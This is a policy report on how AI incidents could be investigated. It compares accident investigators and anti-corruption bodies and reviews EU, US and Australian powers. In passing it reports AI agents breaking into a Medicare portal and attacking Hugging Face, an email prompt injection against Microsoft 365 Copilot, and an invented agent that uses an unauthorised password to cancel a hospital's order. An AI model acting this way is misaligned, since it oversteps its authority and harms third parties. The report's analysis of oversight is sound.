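On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the agency heard about the crash about twelve minutes later and had a team at work the next day. The investigation had 13 parties, including the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer, the pilots' and controllers' unions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

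The last two minutes contained several mistakes and some bad luck. A controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to a different runway, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot said he could see the jet, though he had probably not identified the right aircraft, and asked to keep clear of it by sight. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction. The helicopter was also flying above the maximum altitude for its route.

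The NTSB went on to ask why errors as ordinary as a crew flying too high and a controller not warning the jet could kill so many people, whereas an investigator looking for a culprit could have stopped at the errors themselves. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed the route regularly as its own rules required, and had not acted on data and staff warnings that showed the risk of a collision. The statement of probable cause lists these failures first, before the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the controllers' heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong.

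The investigation was also quick. Five weeks after the crash, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts. The board held a three-day public hearing in the summer and adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the accident. The report has 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 for the FAA and eight for the Army.

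The government could still be held liable for the collision even though the NTSB's investigation did not assign blame. In December 2025, before the NTSB had finished, the government admitted liability in a lawsuit brought by a victim's family.

### The dispute in Congress

The most contested recommendation concerned a technology called ADS-B. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, although the military had an exemption. They do not have to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In before the crash. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to prepare a rule requiring it, but repealed the instruction in 2018.

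In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required both. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* reports that Jennifer Homendy told senators in February that the accident would not have happened if the bill had been law. Later that month the Pentagon withdrew its support for the bill, citing costs and security risks that it did not specify. The House of Representatives then voted 264 to 133 for the bill under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). The bill failed, but would have passed if one opponent had voted for it.

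House committee leaders had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) told them in a letter that it could not support the bill because many provisions fell short, including those on ADS-B In. The committees met with the NTSB several times and rewrote the text. In March the NTSB confirmed in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations.

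The House also passed a bill, leaving two competing versions. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported in July that the agency was still urging the two chambers to reconcile them. Congressional leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026. It requires ADS-B In by 2031, according to *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash* (Blair, 2026). Routine military flights would no longer be exempt from broadcasting their position, according to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the leaders expected the deal to go into a large year-end package, with a vote likely that week.

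The NTSB could not make anyone adopt its recommendations, but its refusal to endorse a weak bill helped to get a stronger one. It had two advantages that a new investigator would probably lack. It had built a reputation over nearly 60 years, and victims' families repeatedly went to the Capitol to press for the changes, whereas an AI incident in which nobody dies would leave no families to do so.

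Even a recommendation with this much support can take years to carry out. If the deal becomes law, aircraft may not have the equipment until six years after the crash. In a statement attached to the final report, one board member argued that some of this delay is unavoidable, because engineers have to develop and certify the equipment. His example was a system that prevents train collisions. The NTSB had called for it for more than 30 years, Congress made it compulsory in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

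### What the NTSB costs and achieves

The NTSB's $145 million budget would pay for 445 staff. According to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), departures and a hiring freeze had left it with 412 by June 2025 to handle more than 1,300 new accidents a year.

The NTSB copes with its caseload by giving most accidents much less attention than it gave the Washington collision. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 1,436 investigation reports that year, of which board members voted on only 18 and staff issued the rest. Investigators travelled to 242 accidents in the United States. An appendix of about 20 pages covers pipeline and railway accidents that the law required the NTSB to investigate but for which it did not complete an investigation. An automatic trigger prevents an agency from choosing only convenient cases, but it does not provide the staff to investigate every case.

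The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it excludes those still open, and the NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable across all kinds of transport, but in aviation it closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable.

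### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress copied much of this design for the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which began work in 1998 and investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. It can enter plants, issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and claimants cannot use its conclusions in damages suits. It has roughly a tenth of the NTSB's budget and usually fewer than 50 staff.

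The US Chemical Safety Board's legal powers look strong, but companies can delay its investigations. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, resisted the board's subpoenas, arguing that the board had no jurisdiction over the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, and the board did not finish its investigation until 2016.

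The board also had trouble learning about accidents. The 1990 law that created it required it to write a rule making companies report accidents, but it did so only in 2020, after a court order. Until then it depended largely on news coverage and on companies' reports to other agencies. It had too few people for the cases it did take. For much of 2020 and 2021 only one of its five board seats was filled, and by mid-2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, which it cleared over roughly the next year and a half.

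The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the board, but Congress kept funding it. The second proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated work that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, could do. But those two agencies write the safety rules for chemical plants, so they would investigate accidents that their own rules might have failed to prevent. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid the same problem.

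Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* shows that the administration still wanted to close the Chemical Safety Board in June 2026. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, connected the plan with a tank failure in Longview, Washington, the previous month. The board does not inspect plants, so the timing, though embarrassing, does not show that the plan made the accident more likely.

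The board was still operating in November 2026, when it renewed a warning about equipment that lets operators shut off leaks from a safe distance. It had linked the lack of this equipment to three disasters in 2019. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) notes that the board's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA about the equipment had been open for more than two years.

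### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was even weaker. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to review serious cyber incidents, and it started work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were senior officials and private security experts who all had other jobs. It had no subpoena power, and no statute protected it.

The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) nevertheless concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In 2023 hackers linked to China had used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge credentials and read email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's account. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, then found that it had no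 evidence for it. It corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

Microsoft cooperated, and its president later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. This is the best evidence that an investigator can succeed without compulsory powers. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the US government, and senior officials were among the victims, so refusing would have hurt the company. A company with less to lose could have declined. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to give the board subpoena power.

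The board's choice of cases was also open to question. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies, but it began with a flaw in widely used software and never reviewed SolarWinds. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board's. The board had been investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies and never finished.

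### Accident investigators and anti-corruption commissions compared

| | NTSB | Typical Australian anti-corruption commission |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident of a kind listed in law; it can add others | A complaint, a referral or, usually, its own decision; it investigates very few of the matters it receives |
| Compulsion | Subpoenas that a court can enforce; witnesses can normally refuse to incriminate themselves | Questioning under oath, with prison for refusal; witnesses must answer but get use immunity |
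| Treatment of individuals | Describes what people did and why, usually by job title, without deciding fault | Can find that a named person acted corruptly |
| Publication | A public report for every completed investigation, with much of the evidence | Some reports and hearings are public; most questioning is private |
| Sanction | None; it makes recommendations | None directly; it can pass evidence to prosecutors and employers |

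For a witness, the main difference is that telling the truth is much riskier before a commission.

### Why people speak more freely

The controller in the Washington collision told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash. The NTSB used this remark to work out how much traffic he could manage, and found that nothing in the tower's procedures or training explained when a controller should ask for help. He might still have said this in a misconduct hearing, but a lawyer would probably have advised him to say less, and he seems to have had nothing to gain by volunteering it there.

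In 2001 Denmark's parliament made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment for what they reported. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to 980 in the first year of the new system. The protection cannot explain the whole increase, because the same law made it an offence not to report. The figures also concern mostly minor incidents, and people may be less frank after a fatal accident.

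In March 2024, during the investigation of the Boeing door plug, Homendy told senators that the NTSB still did not know who had worked on the plug at Boeing's factory. She worried that public attention to the names of front-line workers would discourage others from coming forward for fear of blame, and she told her staff to protect the identities of those who did. The NTSB eventually found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight rather than to the mechanics.

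An investigator cannot promise this kind of protection if prosecutors are interested in the same events. After a petrol pipeline exploded in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and killed three people, several of the operator's employees refused to speak to the NTSB because they feared criminal charges.

### Why this fits deliberate misconduct badly

Excluding blame works best when people made honest mistakes and want to prevent another accident. A promise not to assign fault gives someone who deliberately concealed a danger little reason to confess, since the facts alone could lead to dismissal or prosecution. Such a promise may also look like a way for powerful people to escape responsibility.

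Under US law, the NTSB must let the FBI lead an investigation if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident. The FBI led the investigation of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the NTSB helped with technical work.

The line is harder to draw when investigators are unsure what someone intended. An EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing 217 people. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer caused the crash by the way he moved the controls, but said it had not determined why he did so. That finding was enough for preventing mechanical failures, but the families probably wanted to know his reason most of all.

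Deceit can also occur long before an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Accident investigators explained how the system and the crews' responses led to the crashes, but only a criminal investigation established that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, as the company admitted in 2021. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

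An NTSB-style body would be well suited to finding out why an agent broke into the Medicare portal and why OpenAI took so long to record it, because engineers could discuss their mistakes without worrying that the investigator would call them negligent. It would be much less suited to testing the allegation that OpenAI's leaders hid the wiki activity. If the allegation were true, the leaders would have a strong reason to describe the decision as a misunderstanding about categories. An investigator would need their messages and the power to question them under oath about any differences between the messages and their account.

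## Powers over AI developers in law and in pending bills

In December 2026 several public bodies could already demand a frontier developer's internal records or question its executives, and lawmakers in the United States and Australia were planning further powers. But none of the laws and plans in this table creates a standing investigative body for frontier developers:

| | What starts an inquiry | Power to compel testimony | Access to models and logs | Independence from the executive | Duty to publish |
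|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's own decision, sometimes after a warning from scientists | None under oath; companies must supply information | Yes, including source code | Low; the AI Office is part of the Commission | None for evaluations |
| California and New York frontier laws | Usually a developer's report | None in these laws, but attorneys general have general subpoena powers | None to models | Mixed; elected attorneys general enforce the laws, while agencies under the governors receive the reports | General summaries only |
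| Federal Trade Commission | Its own decision | Yes | Documents and data, within its remit | Weaker since the president removed two commissioners in 2025 | None; it can choose to |
| Congressional committee | A decision by its chair or majority | Yes, but witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves | Documents and data | High, but it is partisan | None |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026) | A developer's report, or an official's order for an assessment | None | Yes, for an outside organisation that the developer hires | Low; the commerce secretary appoints the official in charge | Redacted assessments; only anonymous totals for incidents |
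| Australia's planned regulator | A developer's notice of an incident | None in the November announcement | Independent checks of models | Unsettled; the institute that would test models is inside a government department | None in the November announcement |

The Federal Trade Commission and Congress can question people under oath, but AI is a small part of their work. The specialised AI laws and bills give officials better access to models but no power to examine a witness.

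### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest specialised powers now in force, and the Commission uses them through its AI Office. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the act makes developers keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The information could include an agent's logs or staff messages about an incident. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

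The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Unlike METR at OpenAI, they would not need the developer's invitation.

Under Article 101, a company that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

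Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the Commission put an engineer or executive under oath. The Commission sends its questions to the company, whose lawyers can write the reply. *Orkem v Commission* (1989) also limits what the Commission can ask. In that competition case, the EU's highest court held that the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but cannot make it admit to an infringement.

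A more serious problem for incidents like OpenAI's is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This could cover OpenAI's agents, which were still in training or testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, but nobody intended them to. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that the Commission's powers did not reach the unreleased model behind most of that attack.

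The report the Commission received about the wiki was a disclosure by the company, so it does not show that the Commission has used these powers.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing the most serious risks of its models.

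California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

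California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would exclude both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and the state may never learn of an incident the developer decides not to report.

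State attorneys general could go further than these laws suggest. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the attorney general is elected separately from the governor and can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating possible violations of state law. But the purpose of these investigations is to enforce the law, so they would be poorly suited to an incident that broke no law.

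California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to answer written questions about its business even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, about the effects on children of chatbots that act as companions.

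If the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require documents and testimony under oath. In November 2023 the commissioners authorised staff to use these demands for ten years in AI investigations.

The FTC therefore already has two of the most important features of an anti-corruption commission. It can start a case on its own initiative and make people answer questions, although they can still refuse to incriminate themselves. It could probably investigate whether OpenAI misled customers about the incidents, since a misleading statement can be a deceptive practice. It would have more trouble justifying an inquiry into why an agent attacked a government website in Australia.

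The Federal Trade Commission's independence has also weakened. The law provides for five commissioners from more than one party, but President Trump removed both Democrats in March 2025.

Congressional committees have a wider remit and can investigate almost anything on which Congress might legislate. They can subpoena executives and internal records, and defying a subpoena can be a crime. But the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute, and enforcing a subpoena in court can take longer than the time left before the next election.

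A committee's chair or majority normally decides whether to issue a subpoena. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so the Democrats Greg Casar and Richard Blumenthal could write to OpenAI but could not force it to reply. The Republican chairman who had joined the request for a briefing in July was better placed to compel a response.

If a witness refuses to incriminate himself, a congressional committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order that grants him immunity and compels him to testify. The immunity also covers evidence derived from his testimony (derivative use immunity), which can ruin a prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified with immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses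 at his trial. The damage was similar in the Australian case of *Lee*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

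Obernolte and Trahan had released an earlier draft of the bill in June, before the incidents, but the incidents prompted proposals to change it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted new language on keeping models contained.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the one before it:

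| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
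| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports and license the outside organisations. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill sets no fixed term and gives no protection from dismissal. NTSB members, by contrast, serve five-year terms and need Senate confirmation.

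The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, which makes the bill broader than California's law. The bill would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

The Medicare breach shows what this might change. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it amounted to loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August. The maximum penalty is $1 million per day of violation. A company that waited until 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the Australian government, could therefore have owed up to $26 million, which is a modest deterrent for a company of OpenAI's size.

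Australia might still not have been told about the incident, because the report would go to the US Commerce Department and the bill does not require the department or the developer to notify the victim. The under secretary would have to limit access to incident reports to staff who need to know, although state attorneys general could request copies.

The bill does not define loss of control either. A developer could decide that an incident fell outside the term, much as OpenAI did when it classified the wiki activity, and an official who relied on the developer's reports could not easily find out.

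**Outside assessors.** The assessment of very large developers would fix several problems with METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI. The assessor would have a right to unredacted records, systems and staff, and the developer could face daily penalties for refusing. The assessor would have to disclose any material limit on the work in its report. The report would go to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove a passage before the government saw it.

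After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment. This is the closest the bill comes to an investigation, but the bill defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's safety framework, governance and precautions are adequate. To judge the precautions, an assessor might need to find out why an agent broke into a website, but would have no duty to give a full account of the incident or say who knew about it.

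The right of access to staff is also weaker than a summons. It obliges the company to make its employees available, but no employee would have to take an oath or answer a particular question. If an engineer and an executive gave different accounts of a meeting, the assessor could report the disagreement but could not compel either to explain it.

The developer would also choose the assessor, from a list of organisations licensed by the government. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose the licence if it missed serious problems. These safeguards are useful, but an assessor that wanted to keep its client would still have a reason to be lenient, as METR had. The European Commission can avoid this problem by appointing experts itself.

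A very large developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days, and explain the redactions. The under secretary could read the full version and rule on whether a redaction was too broad. In its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, METR could say that the company had removed something, but could not ask anyone to overrule the company.

Incident reports would remain confidential. From 2028, the under secretary would send Congress and the president an annual summary of them containing only anonymous, aggregated information. The public might learn, for example, that developers had lost control of a model four times in a year, but not which developers or how. The bill also exempts assessments and supporting documents held by the government from freedom of information requests.

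**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a danger that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

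The government would therefore have more power to stop a model than to investigate what it had done. The secretary would have to state the facts behind a final order, but the bill gives the secretary no subpoena power to collect them. Most of the facts would come from the developer and the assessor it hired.

**Employees and state laws.** Anyone, including a developer's own staff, could report an incident to the under secretary in confidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee who used this channel could lose their job. This is a serious omission, because insiders are the most likely to know about an incident that a developer has decided not to report. California's law protects some employees who work on safety, and the bill would probably leave that protection in place.

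The July bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting where catastrophic risks are concerned. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of legislation the bill is meant to override. The June draft proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. Attorneys general could still sue developers under the federal act.

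Replacing three reporting systems with one makes sense if the federal one is at least as good. The bill is stronger than California's law on incidents where nobody is hurt. But states could no longer improve on it, and the official in charge would answer to a cabinet secretary who might also be trying to help American AI companies grow.

The bill may change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

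### Other bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed an AI Safety Board. Of the American bills, his comes closest in form to creating a standing body, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, blocked it on 29 September 2026. Creating a board would not guarantee that it lasts, since the government removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in a day.

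Senator Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, has a bill on reporting AI incidents. Reports would help an investigator decide where to look, but someone would still have to check them and search for incidents that developers had missed.

Two Democrats and one Republican in the House are preparing a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

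Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the two proposals treat the states differently. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules, and a state that wanted its own investigator would have more freedom than under the FRONTIER Act. Still, the measures the sponsors announced are mainly those of a regulator, which sets rules and punishes companies for breaking them.

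The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Congress is also considering Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, which the House science committee advanced in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but would not by itself let its staff demand a developer's logs.

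### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could seek significant penalties against companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The industry department's AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

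A rule requiring rapid notice would address delays like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's reports, the notice would go to the government of the country whose system the agent had attacked. Enforcement may be harder, because the company's staff and records would mostly be in the United States. Australia would need either the company's cooperation or enough control over its Australian business to make refusal expensive.

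The government also accepted its rapid review's recommendation to consider criminal law reforms. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the harm, so the offence would suit incidents where an AI agent acted without instructions.

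Such an offence would make investigations harder in another way. Whether a company took reasonable steps depends on what its staff knew and did, so engineers might refuse to talk to investigators, as employees did after the Bellingham pipeline explosion. Australia could reduce this risk by giving individuals use immunity while leaving the company open to prosecution.

The plan also does not specify who would investigate. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government has said much more about penalties than about investigators, but it could still add an investigative power to the legislation it plans for 2027.

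### Evaluators inside the companies

Other proposals would put outsiders inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for evaluators inside frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A policy proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), recommends independent examiners modeled on those who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive after an incident, when the important decisions have already been made.

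A reporting law alone would not reveal an incident that the developer overlooked or decided not to report, but an evaluator on site could notice it. But being on site does not give an evaluator the right to read executives' messages or publish findings. METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and still could not publish most of its best evidence.

Amodei's support is useful, but the details of a law matter more than a company's general position. A month before he gave it, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

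Another weakness of voluntary arrangements, and of the White House accord on AI of 29 September, is that they cannot create a legal penalty for refusing to answer questions. Evaluators would need a statute if a company stopped cooperating.

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to share its outlook. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks they worked in. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, because there are few developers and each could offer them a job.

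## Collecting evidence inside an AI company

A legal right to demand records is of little use once the records are gone. After a door plug came off a Boeing plane in January 2024, the NTSB could not hear what the pilots said during the accident, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had already recorded over it. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. Someone investigating an AI company would have the same problem with many more kinds of evidence, some of which last less than a second.

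### What there is to collect

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the evidence about an agent into three categories:

- Activity logs cover everything that went into the agent and came out of it, including the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation and access covers the exact model version and its settings, how the developer trained it, what changed in each update and, in serious cases, a way to run the model.
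- Tool information covers what the agent's browser, accounts and programs let it do, how it got into them, and what state they were in before and afterwards.

An investigator needs evidence from inside the company because similar incidents can have different causes. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices do not show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults might need different repairs, and the logs and the model's reasoning would help an investigator tell which one occurred.

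This list mostly covers the AI system. To find out what the company knew, an investigator would also want the model's pre-release test results, staff messages, board papers, and records of who could change or stop the agent.

### Three levels of access

An investigator's conclusions depend first on what they can access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). Full ("white-box") access includes the model itself and its training data, and normally only the developer has it. A business that uses someone else's model has partial ("grey-box") access, which covers its own logs, instructions and documents but not the model's internals. Outside ("black-box") access covers only inputs, outputs and their timing.

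Investigators often get some kinds of access but not others. At OpenAI, METR read the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But it could not run the main model or search the company's systems, so it had to ask for each set of data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun put an external regulator in the outside group because it needs the developer's cooperation to get further access. A body with compulsory powers could demand that access, so its level of access would depend mainly on its statute.

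### How fast it disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

| Evidence, most short-lived first | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Working memory of the AI chips | Later calculations overwrite it, sometimes during the same request |
| 2. The full text in front of the model | It usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it |
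| 3. Messages and commands in transit | Only a recorder that is already running can catch them |
| 4. Memory of the computer that runs the agent | It goes when the machine restarts |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | They last as long as the company keeps them, if it keeps any |
| 6. Documents the agent can search | They change whenever someone adds or removes one |
| 7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | They exist only if the agent's software saves them |
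| 8. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | They are stable, but the developer may retire that version |
| 9. Training data and training records | They last longest, and usually stay with the developer |

Nobody has yet tested this order on a large set of real investigations, but its main lesson is still convincing. The evidence most likely to explain an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get. For example, training records may show why a model behaves as it does, but the developer has them. The first few items may disappear before anyone knows something has gone wrong.

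### An invented case

Suppose a medical wholesaler uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to find scarce supplies. On Tuesday night the agent logs in to a supplier's ordering system with a password nobody gave it, cancels a hospital's order for surgical gloves and reserves the gloves for the wholesaler. The developer had updated the model a week earlier and updates it again on Wednesday. The supplier notices the cancellation on Thursday, and a standing investigative body opens a case on Friday.

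The developer has full access to the evidence, the wholesaler has partial access and the supplier is an outsider.

The investigator first orders all three companies to stop deleting data. The supplier can save its server logs, which show when someone logged in and what they cancelled, but not why. The wholesaler can save the agent's logs and documents, and the developer can save the model version, its training records and staff messages.

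The wholesaler will want to switch the agent off, but that could destroy whatever is still in memory. AI Investigations, a website that offers guidance on investigating such incidents, recommends cancelling the agent's passwords first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort. This order is sensible as long as the early steps stop the harm.

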